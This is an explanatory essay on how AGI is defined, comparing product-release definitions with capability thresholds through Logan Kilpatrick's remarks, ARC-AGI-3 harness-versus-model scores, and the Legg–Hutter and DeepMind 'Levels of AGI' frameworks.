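# Defining AGI as a Product Milestone or a Capability Threshold

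## What does "AGI" mean, and why do people disagree about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do many different kinds of task, roughly as a person can. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess. Most people who use the term AGI would accept that much, but they disagree about how many tasks the system must do, how well, compared with whom, and whether it must be in use outside the laboratory. The definition can matter a good deal because the leading AI companies have made AGI their goal, and because for some years the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft changed the two companies' rights once AGI arrived.

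### Where the term came from

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel told this story in 2011 in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, and added that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. The editors decided against "strong AI" because the philosopher John Searle had given it a different meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfairly dismissive name for a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue.

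The chess computer Deep Blue was part of the reason some researchers wanted a new term. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of building broadly capable machines and were instead training computers to win at single games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative used to divide researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time.

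Goertzel admitted from the start that "general" was a problem, since no real system is good at everything. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, raises a second difficulty by separating the range of things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models (networks trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, but they would attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford judged by range and announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, judges by how a system learns, and thinks a truly intelligent one would not need to take in the entire internet first. More test scores would not settle the disagreement, because these researchers use different criteria for AGI.

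### From general ability towards work and money

The early descriptions concerned a system's inner workings as well as its results. Sun's history of the term, *agi (disambiguation)*, quotes Goertzel's description, which called for "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, instead proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

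OpenAI took up the second idea. Its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is usually what people mean by OpenAI's definition, but the company has since described AGI without mentioning economically valuable work. In July 2019 it described an AGI as a system able to master more fields than any one human, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an OpenAI web page that was online in 2024, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

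Sun cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) asks how an AI would "generate" a profit and whether the value would have to be new. A numerical threshold has the advantage of being specific, but this one has very little to do with what Goertzel and Legg were trying to name.

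Sun sees the history of AGI definitions as a drift towards ones that are measurable, practical and achievable. Some observers attribute this to companies shifting from research to selling products, while others suspect companies of lowering the target to match what their current systems can do. Mitchell attributes part of the drift to the difficulty of robotics. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and "grease a car". Robots continued to struggle with physical objects, and the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

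The drift is real, though OpenAI's own texts don't follow it neatly, since the definition about work came before the two about ability. The company's latest statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), doesn't define AGI. It sets the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" and repeats that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Its principles are mostly about spreading power, access and prosperity widely and about coping with new risks.

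### The model, the harness and the product

A small example shows what a product adds. A programmer's software is failing its tests, which are short programs that check whether the main program works. The programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

Claude Code contains a model, Claude. A model is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs, and Claude's output is text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model on its own answers one prompt and stops, and that it keeps no memory between calls. It can write the command to run tests, but something else has to run that command.

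That something else is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this request as an example. The harness runs the tests and passes the error messages to the model. The model issues requests to find and read the relevant files, and the harness carries them out. The model then writes a correction, the harness saves it and reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats if they still fail. Anthropic's glossary states that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The programmer can switch from one Claude model to another without changing the harness. Many writers call the harness "scaffolding", although some engineers use that word only for the instructions and memory that shape the model's behaviour.

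The product is everything the programmer gets: the model and harness, a terminal window or desktop app to type into, settings for what the agent may do without asking, and connections to services such as Slack.

A model often can't repair a broken program alone but can with its harness, so whether "AI" can do it depends on which of the two the word refers to. The same ambiguity runs through arguments about AGI. Some people hold that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right scaffolding. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, Todd doubts that models have the raw intelligence, since he thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill. Even if they did have it, he argues, building the scaffolding is a big part of the challenge, and nobody has AGI until somebody has built it. His reply is convincing if AGI means a working system. It doesn't help someone who wants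 to know what a model could do with a better harness, which is a sensible question to ask before releasing the model.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Suppose that in January 2030 a company finds that its newest model, in a harness only its own staff can use, does nearly all the office work a skilled person can do. The company starts selling the system in September. By 2034, half of all firms use it every week. By 2040, national statistics show that output per worker has jumped and that AI does most of the office work people used to be paid for. Any of these events could mark the arrival of AGI, depending on how the term is defined.

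Anyone who defines AGI by a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of performance over a stated range of tasks, will answer January 2030, when nobody outside the company had seen the system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses this kind of definition. It sets out tasks that test for the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and its scope note states that the result does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper also defines AGI by capability, grading systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks.

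Under the product definition, AGI arrived in September 2030. This definition requires a released product that does what its users expect of general intelligence, and there were no users before that month.

Hardly anyone defines AGI by wide use, but the $100 billion profit threshold comes close, because profits that large require a great many paying customers. That threshold would be reached sometime in the early 2030s, depending on the price.

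People who look for the economic effect itself would choose 2040. One version of the economic-substitution threshold requires AI to actually do a stated share of the paid work that people do. Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, also fits this view, although he offered it as a separate idea, not as a definition of AGI.

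The OpenAI Charter is harder to place. It belongs to the economic-substitution family, and the two recent surveys of definitions that classify it, one by J. E. Aguilera Briones and one by the research organisation RAND, both put it with the economic definitions. But the Charter uses the word "outperform", and a system could literally outperform people at most valuable work while sitting unused in a laboratory. On that reading, the date in this example is again January 2030. The family therefore has two versions, one about what AI *could* do and one about what it *does*, and they give dates ten years apart here. The gap may be smaller in practice, since it is hard to show that a system could do most jobs without letting it try some.

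*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND survey by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a similar chain with three stages: a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change. (AI models drafted most of the survey's prose, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Computer scientists tend to forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. They may also disagree about facts, but nobody can tell until they say which stage they mean.

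It is unclear how long the chain takes. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed its own spread. If the whole chain took a year, the choice of definition would matter much less than it does in the example above.

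The stages also differ in who can see them. The first probably happens inside one company, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can establish broad, real-world ability with any certainty. A release is visible to everyone. Economic effects show up in public statistics, but by then it is too late to prepare for them.

Another way to date AGI is to ignore the chain and use the date a company announces it. Under this announcement criterion, the date could be any of those above, or one before the system worked at all, and there would be no date if the company said nothing. Sun predicted something like this, with some company declaring AGI, people arguing about it online, and the world looking much the same as the day before.

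On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). According to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". People who accept the announcement criterion could therefore still disagree about whether OpenAI had met it.

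### Describing an idea and settling a dispute

A loose definition can still be useful. Goertzel wanted a phrase for a book cover and a shared name for a small group of researchers, so readers only needed to get the general idea. The looseness becomes a problem when people use the phrase in a contract, law or bet, because two parties with opposite interests then have to decide whether a particular system qualifies.

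*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sets out what that second job requires. Independent, competent judges should be able to reach the same verdict, and a party with a stake in the verdict should not be able to skew it. Familiar definitions fall short because they leave important details unspecified. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what help either side may have, and whoever fills in those details largely decides the result. The threshold also has to be fixed before the results are known. It must also be possible for a system to fail, because otherwise a pass provides no information.

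Aguilera Briones scores the Charter definition as "partial" on all five criteria. The definition compares AI with human workers but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, or what it may cost. It clearly describes what OpenAI was aiming for in 2018, but a court would find it harder to apply.

Aguilera Briones then tests a typical claim that AGI has arrived, which is that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could meet a definition based on task performance. It did not meet definitions based on graded levels of capability, a human cognitive profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. Economic definitions yielded no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and approaches that reject a single threshold yielded none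 because they do not accept the question. The individual scores call for some caution because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and AI has advanced considerably since. The differences between the verdicts are harder to dismiss, because the claim and the evidence were the same for every definition.

Aguilera Briones thinks better evidence alone won't settle the disagreement, drawing on the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Gallie held that competent users of some terms in politics, art and morality will always disagree about them because the terms mix description with appraisal. "Intelligence" seems to be one of these terms. Calling a system generally intelligent partly describes what it does and partly says that it has earned a certain standing, and companies, their customers and their critics have different reasons for granting or refusing that standing.

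A definition of AGI might have uses other than settling disputes. People who just need a shared vocabulary can use a definition that would be too vague for a contract. A forecaster wants one tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor public standard. A safety rule has to take effect early, and its drafters may reasonably accept some false alarms because each one leads to a delay and some extra testing, whereas a false alarm in a contract would transfer one company's rights to another.

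## Why would anyone define AGI as a product?

Logan Kilpatrick has been predicting since the end of 2024 that AGI will turn out to be a product. He runs Google AI Studio, which outside programmers use to build software on Google's Gemini models, and he worked at OpenAI before that. His job is turning models into products, so he has some stake in the answer, but he has also given reasons for his prediction.

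### What Kilpatrick has said

The earliest version is Kilpatrick's social media post of 30 December 2024, which appears in Windows Central's *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"*. He wrote that people used to expect AGI to be a turning point in history, but that it would probably "just look a lot like a product release", with many versions and similar products from competitors soon afterwards. He thought this was likely the best outcome for humanity. The post doesn't explain why AGI would arrive this way.

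Kilpatrick gave his reasons in June 2025 in *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what was still missing from AGI and suggested memory. Kilpatrick agreed. He guessed that models were already close to smart enough, and might only need to be 50% better at reasoning and at handling long inputs. Memory seemed to him a different sort of problem, because it meant bringing up the right things at the right time, and he expected somebody to solve it by building around the model. They would "weave together the right components at the product level", and users would say the result felt like AGI. The model by itself, he said, "isn't able to do all those things". He allowed that developers might one day train memory into the model, but he thought that was a long way off.

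In April 2026 he returned to the subject in AI Native Dev's *Logan Kilpatrick on Who Ships AGI* (2026). He said he would be "very surprised" if AGI turned out to be a chat window where people type questions. He expected something "very orchestrated", with many parts and a complicated interface. Then, just after Google's 2026 developer conference, he said that models are absorbing the software around them, which seems to conflict with that expectation.

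### Three different claims

"AGI will be a product" can be a prediction that people will first notice AGI when they use a product. It can also be a claim that general intelligence belongs to the model and its harness together, not to the model alone (the system claim). Or it can be a definition that dates AGI to a product's release (the product definition). A stricter version dates AGI to the product's commercial success, as the $100 billion profit test did.

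Kilpatrick makes the prediction every time. He makes the system claim in June 2025, but only for the near future, since he admits that memory could move into the model. He never quite states the product definition. He comes closest when he says a product experience will be what "gets us to AGI", but in the same answer he complains that everyone has a different definition, and he doesn't offer his own.

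His later remarks also suggest that a successful product wouldn't be enough for him. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, he said that AI coding already felt a bit like "narrow superintelligence". He expected the same in other fields where answers are easy to check, such as maths and finance, before anyone reached AGI. Programmers were by then paying for coding agents and using them every day, but Kilpatrick still didn't call the agents AGI, because they weren't general.

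None of the three claims implies another. The American GPS satellites were fully working by 1995, but most people first noticed them years later, through a car's navigation unit or a phone. It would still be odd to say that satellite navigation didn't exist until then. In the same way, the prediction that the public will recognise AGI through products could be true even if the product definition is false.

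The system claim doesn't lead to the product definition either. In the earlier example, a company had a highly capable system, consisting of a model and a harness, in January 2030 and began selling it in September. If general intelligence belongs to that combination, the company had it in January. Even if the company had trained everything into the model, making the system claim false, most people would still have used it through an app. Anyone who dates AGI to its release needs a separate argument for doing so.

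### What a model lacks on its own

The system claim assumes that harnesses supply something models lack. A model keeps no memory of its own between calls, because its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people use it.

Kilpatrick also has context in mind, meaning the files, messages and facts that a particular job requires. On AI Native Dev he described prompt engineering, or writing careful instructions for a model, as a bug. Models couldn't fetch the information they needed, so people had to find the relevant documents and paste them into a chat box. Newer research tools take a loosely worded question and visit hundreds or thousands of websites to gather what they need.

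Models lack memory and context today, but this may not last. When Kilpatrick raised memory in 2025, Labenz pointed to Titans, a Google design that adds a memory module to the network and had handled up to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says people currently handle memory by managing what goes into the model's input. Her company wants models to store what they learn in their weights. If that works, models will have their own memory, and this part of Kilpatrick's case will be out of date.

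Coding agents are the usual evidence that a harness can fill the gap. In its write-up of the April interview, AI Native Dev draws a parallel with coding models, which could write code before harnesses made them useful to working programmers. It doesn't quote Kilpatrick making that comparison, but he gives a similar example about video games. He thinks current models are good enough for an untrained person to make a fun game by describing it, but that someone who knows how games work still needs to put the right software around the model, including a way to generate the characters and scenery.

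In the coding example, the models and their harnesses improved over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the harnesses contributed. Measuring a harness's contribution requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. The best-known comparison of this kind uses a set of puzzle games.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules, and even what counts as winning, by trying things. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before.

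To score each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the AI took, then square the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean the AI won 60% of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

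In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the new model, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game, replies with an action, and can include notes in its reply to read on later turns. The harness doesn't keep the long private reasoning the model does before replying, but the adapter keeps it from one request to the next. The adapter also uses compaction, replacing the earlier part of the record with a condensed version when the record grows too long.

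A chess player in the standard condition would have the score sheet and a few notes, but would forget the plan behind each move after making it. That player would do worse and waste time working everything out again. On the games that Astra solved under both conditions, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens and took roughly a quarter of the time.

The two famous numbers aren't quite comparable, because they come from different reasoning-effort settings. The gap is large both at the maximum setting (62.7% and 98.6%) and two settings lower (54.8% and 99.9%). With reasoning effort set to "none", where there should be little private reasoning to retain, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. So retained reasoning may not fully explain the gap, and compaction may matter a good deal.

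Astra's score needed both a better model and a harness that let it remember what it was doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in crediting the harness alone. In July, OpenAI had tried nearly the same two changes on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra, with the same kind of help, scored 99.9% on a harder set. If the harness alone were responsible for that result, GPT-5.6 Sol should have come much closer.

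Other companies' models show a similar gap between harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores of 49.8% and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 70.3% and 100% for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness with 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists top scores, puts it at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2.

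### Is the adapter part of the model?

There is a good case for counting the adapter as part of the model. It contains no hints about the games and no tools for solving them, and it passes the model's own earlier reasoning back to it. OpenAI points out that it trains its models to work with access to their past reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, both keep that reasoning. The human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they kept their memories between moves.

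ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, using whatever notes it chooses to leave itself. After the Astra results, it decided to publish both scores, with labels.

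In the terms used here, the adapter is a harness, because it is software outside the weights that gives the model memory. But it is very general, since it would do the same job for a tax return as for a puzzle game. That generality matters more than whether the adapter counts as a harness.

In an earlier experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without a harness. The benchmark's designers concluded that scores with such harnesses don't measure progress towards AGI, because much of the intelligence in the harnesses comes from the people who wrote them.

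If engineers have to adapt the harness for each new kind of problem, the model and harness together aren't generally intelligent, however well they perform on problems the engineers have prepared them for. The claim that the system is generally intelligent is believable only if the same harness works across many kinds of task. Kilpatrick seems to accept something similar about models, since he says a model isn't general if it can't work in a harness other than its own.

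Astra's adapter mostly passes that test, so the 99.9% score is decent evidence that what a system can do depends on more than its weights. But the score doesn't support defining AGI as a product. ARC Prize got it in testing, with no customers or user interface, and would have got the same score if OpenAI had never put Astra on sale. ARC Prize also says the result isn't proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

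### Do people judge AI by what they use?

The prediction about recognition depends on a different premise, that people form their opinions of AI from the products they use. Kilpatrick thinks the usual discussion focuses too much on models, explaining, "I just don't think that's actually how people are going to feel." This is surely true of most users. They notice whether a form got filled in, but don't know or care which part of the system remembered their address.

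The companies encourage this. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%, which is the score for the model with the adapter. The page also announces an update to the Codex harness that makes computer use faster, and it reports the combined effect of the new model and the updated harness as a 1.9-fold increase in speed on one test. Customers can't tell how much of that increase comes from the model, and they have little reason to ask.

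Kilpatrick's December 2024 prediction looks fairly good so far. OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" came with a product release, and similar products followed quickly, at least by the standard of this one benchmark. Within ten weeks of Astra, both Google and Anthropic had models above 97% on ARC Prize's list. This doesn't settle whether any of these models is AGI, and Kilpatrick could be right about how AGI arrives even if it hasn't arrived yet.

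But users' opinions are weak evidence of general intelligence. Most people use a product for a few jobs, and a system that does those jobs well will impress them whether or not it can do others. A confusing interface could also hide abilities the system has. Kilpatrick needs the premise only to forecast what people will say, and it does support that forecast.

### A definition from investors

Some people go further than Kilpatrick and offer a definition. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published *2026*, an essay announcing that AGI has arrived in the form of coding agents and other "long-horizon agents", which can work on a task for a long time without help. The essay gives what it calls a functional definition, as opposed to a technical one: "AGI is the ability to figure things out."

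The essay breaks this ability into knowledge, reasoning and iteration. Models get knowledge from their initial training on large amounts of text. They reason by doing more computation before they answer. Iteration means trying something, seeing that it hasn't worked and trying something else. Sequoia thinks agents became good enough at this around the end of 2025.

Its main example is a company founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn but can't tell from them who is good at the work. It then searches recordings of conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following online, and looks for people who have recently gone quiet, which might mean they are unhappy at work. After 31 minutes, it has chosen one person and drafted an email.

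Most people would say that a human who did this had figured something out, but as a definition the example leaves open how many kinds of problem the agent has to figure out, how often it has to succeed, and how much help it can have. The essay acknowledges that agents still invent facts and "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", and it estimates that they can work reliably for about 30 minutes. A person who could work reliably for only that long would be hard to employ. A few months later, Kilpatrick called much the same coding agents narrow.

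The essay says "We are investors" and disclaims any authority to give a technical definition. Investors want to know whether somebody can build a business on these systems, and the definition suits both that question and their interests. The essay lists products that a customer can already "hire" as a lawyer, a recruiter or a medical specialist, and it describes harness design as the natural territory of companies that build applications, which are the companies that a firm like Sequoia funds. This doesn't make the essay wrong about what agents can do, but its authors gain if readers believe that AGI is here and that start-ups can sell it.

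An unreleased agent could also figure things out, so even this isn't fully a product definition. Hebbia's *Artificial General Intelligence is a Product Problem* makes the product part of the definition. It argues that existing models could do almost any task if someone orchestrated them correctly, and it lists the features that "a product must" have to achieve true AGI. Hebbia sells AI software, and the list also describes the kind of product it would like to sell.

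### When the model absorbs the harness

Kilpatrick raised one of the best objections to his own slogan. In his 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that "the model is not the model anymore". Two years earlier, "model" had meant a set of weights that took in and produced text, but it had come to mean a sprawling system built around the weights, with web search, the ability to run code, and its own harness. He expected that within about 12 months, models would absorb much of what start-ups were building into their harnesses.

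There are good precedents. Kilpatrick told The Cognitive Revolution that Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations, originally needed 14 steps to produce one, and better models cut that to four. Labenz said that at his own company, an elaborate procedure for choosing among a customer's photographs had shrunk to a single request. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a more important case. Researchers at Google found that GPT-3 and other models did better on reasoning problems when the prompt contained worked examples with every step written out. OpenAI developed the idea internally and then released o1, a model that reasons this way without being prompted to.

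If this continues, the claim that "AGI will be a product and not a model" could be true one year and false the next, even though the system as a whole kept the same abilities. A definition is not much use if it depends on where engineers draw the line between model and harness.

The best reply is that "absorb" covers two different changes. OpenAI trained o1's new behaviour into its weights, so the model itself now does something that used to require prompting. With web search and code execution, the provider usually runs the extra software on its own computers and sells access to the bundle under the model's name. In that case the system claim is as true as before, because the harness still exists even though the customer can't see it.

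Kilpatrick adds that outside harnesses tend to stay "a couple of steps ahead" of what the models include. If he is right, the most capable system will always be a model with an outside harness, even though the model now includes what earlier harnesses added.

Recent scores fit a mixture of these changes. Under the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% with Astra in September and 70.3% with GPT-6.2 in November. The newer models score much higher without the adapter than the older ones did, but they still score higher with it. The narrowing gap is hard to interpret because scores with the adapter have reached the top of the scale.

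Models have also begun to build their own harnesses. ARC Prize tried Astra in a more elaborate setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then others to fight and to predict where the guards would patrol. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested the idea more systematically on the 25 public games. It compared a fixed harness with versions in which the agent could revise either its memory alone or its memory, skills and tools together, and found clear benefits from allowing revisions. ARC Prize warns against treating results on the public games as a measure of progress towards AGI. Still, the model may end up doing part of the work of weaving the components together, which Kilpatrick imagined a thoughtful product team doing.

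Despite the objection, a weaker version of the system claim still holds. It makes sense to test a model together with its harness and to state what the harness contained, as ARC Prize now does. Calling the combination a "product" adds nothing, and the distinction between "product" and "model" reflects the current state of engineering, which may soon change.

### When the best system isn't for sale

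A more basic problem with the product definition is that a company might build a generally intelligent system and not release it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models, which produced some of the most striking results of late 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra helped formalise and check the proof. Anthropic had a similar case in December. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, one of its internal models found the counterexample that settled that problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

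These results show that a company's best system may be one that its customers can't use. They also show that people can be impressed by a system without using it, because mathematicians can read a proof. Someone could therefore recognise AGI from its published work before any product existed. The results don't show that either internal model is AGI, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics and poor at other things, and AGI Society rightly warns against adding up the abilities of several systems and crediting them to one.

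Safe Superintelligence is an even harder case for the product definition. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company with a plan to go straight to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without selling intermediate products. If the plan succeeded, the company would have a superintelligence, but AGI would not yet have arrived under the product definition. Sutskever has since softened the plan somewhat, telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier if progress took a long time, or to let the world get used to powerful AI.

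In the same statement as his first prediction, Kilpatrick said that a "straight shot" to superintelligence looked more probable every month, Windows Central reports. He had once thought this route unlikely to work because a company that sells products can use them to improve its models and stay ahead of rivals. He changed his mind after seeing how much models improved when they did more computation on each question. He apparently saw no conflict between the two forecasts, and there is none if he was only predicting how most people would encounter AGI.

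Defenders of the product view could reply that nobody gets to general intelligence without products. In 2026 Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital that it was very hard to make a good model for long programming jobs without a product that people used for them. He said Google had learned this, and had therefore brought in people from the coding company Windsurf, who went on to build its Antigravity tool. The internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic aren't counterexamples, since both companies sell products and learn from them. Safe Superintelligence would be one if it succeeded without a product. But even if the reply is correct, it only means that products help companies build AGI, and a company could still build it and never release it.

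A better reply is to accept the strange result and say that the product definition marks the date of a public event. On this view, AGI matters when people can use it, and an unreleased system hasn't yet changed anything for them. Release also lets outsiders try the system on thousands of tasks its developers never thought of, which is a better check on generality than the company's own claims. Both points are reasonable, and a business deciding when to reorganise its work might sensibly wait for release.

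If AGI is defined as a product, the term no longer refers to what a system can do. If two companies had identical systems and only one had started selling, only that company's system could count as AGI, and a company could put off the arrival of AGI by delaying a launch. That would be a serious defect in a rule about internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company), because a system would not count as AGI until after the period the rule was supposed to cover.

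## What does it mean to define AGI by what a system can do?

A capability threshold avoids that defect because it doesn't depend on launch dates, but somebody still has to decide what a system must be able to do, how well, and with how much help. The best-known capability definitions answer these questions very differently, even though Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, helped write two of them.

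### Every task at once

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They condensed experts' informal definitions of human intelligence into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, and it sends the agent both observations and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing.

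One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

Their measure adds up an agent's results over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

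- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence".
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them.
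- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

If a simple guessing game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 20 (it would really take far more), the guessing game has a weight of 1/32 and chess about one in a million. An agent that plays perfect chess and does nothing else scores about 0.000001 across the two games. An agent that can't play chess but earns half the reward in the guessing game scores about 0.016, or 16,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

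Nobody can calculate Υ exactly because nobody can calculate K. To be sure of finding the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they produce. Some never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so any real test has to use a sample. Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the task "not straightforward".

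Legg and Hutter don't think this counts against the definition, which they compare with the definition of randomness. If mathematicians called a sequence random whenever it passed a certain list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and keep improving the tests. A similar problem can arise when companies train models for a popular benchmark.

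The weights are more open to question. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language changes K by a limited number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice, but a difference of 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

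The bigger problem for deciding when AGI has arrived is that the scale doesn't show where human level is. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Their measure defines what it means for one system to be more intelligent than another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it that way, describing progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

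### Levels measured against people

Sixteen years after that paper with Hutter, Legg was part of a Google DeepMind group, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, that used human performance as the standard. Their 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI*, places systems on a grid of performance and generality.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
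| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the grid in which Deep Blue is a Virtuoso narrow system and no general system has reached that level. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by the term. That level requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

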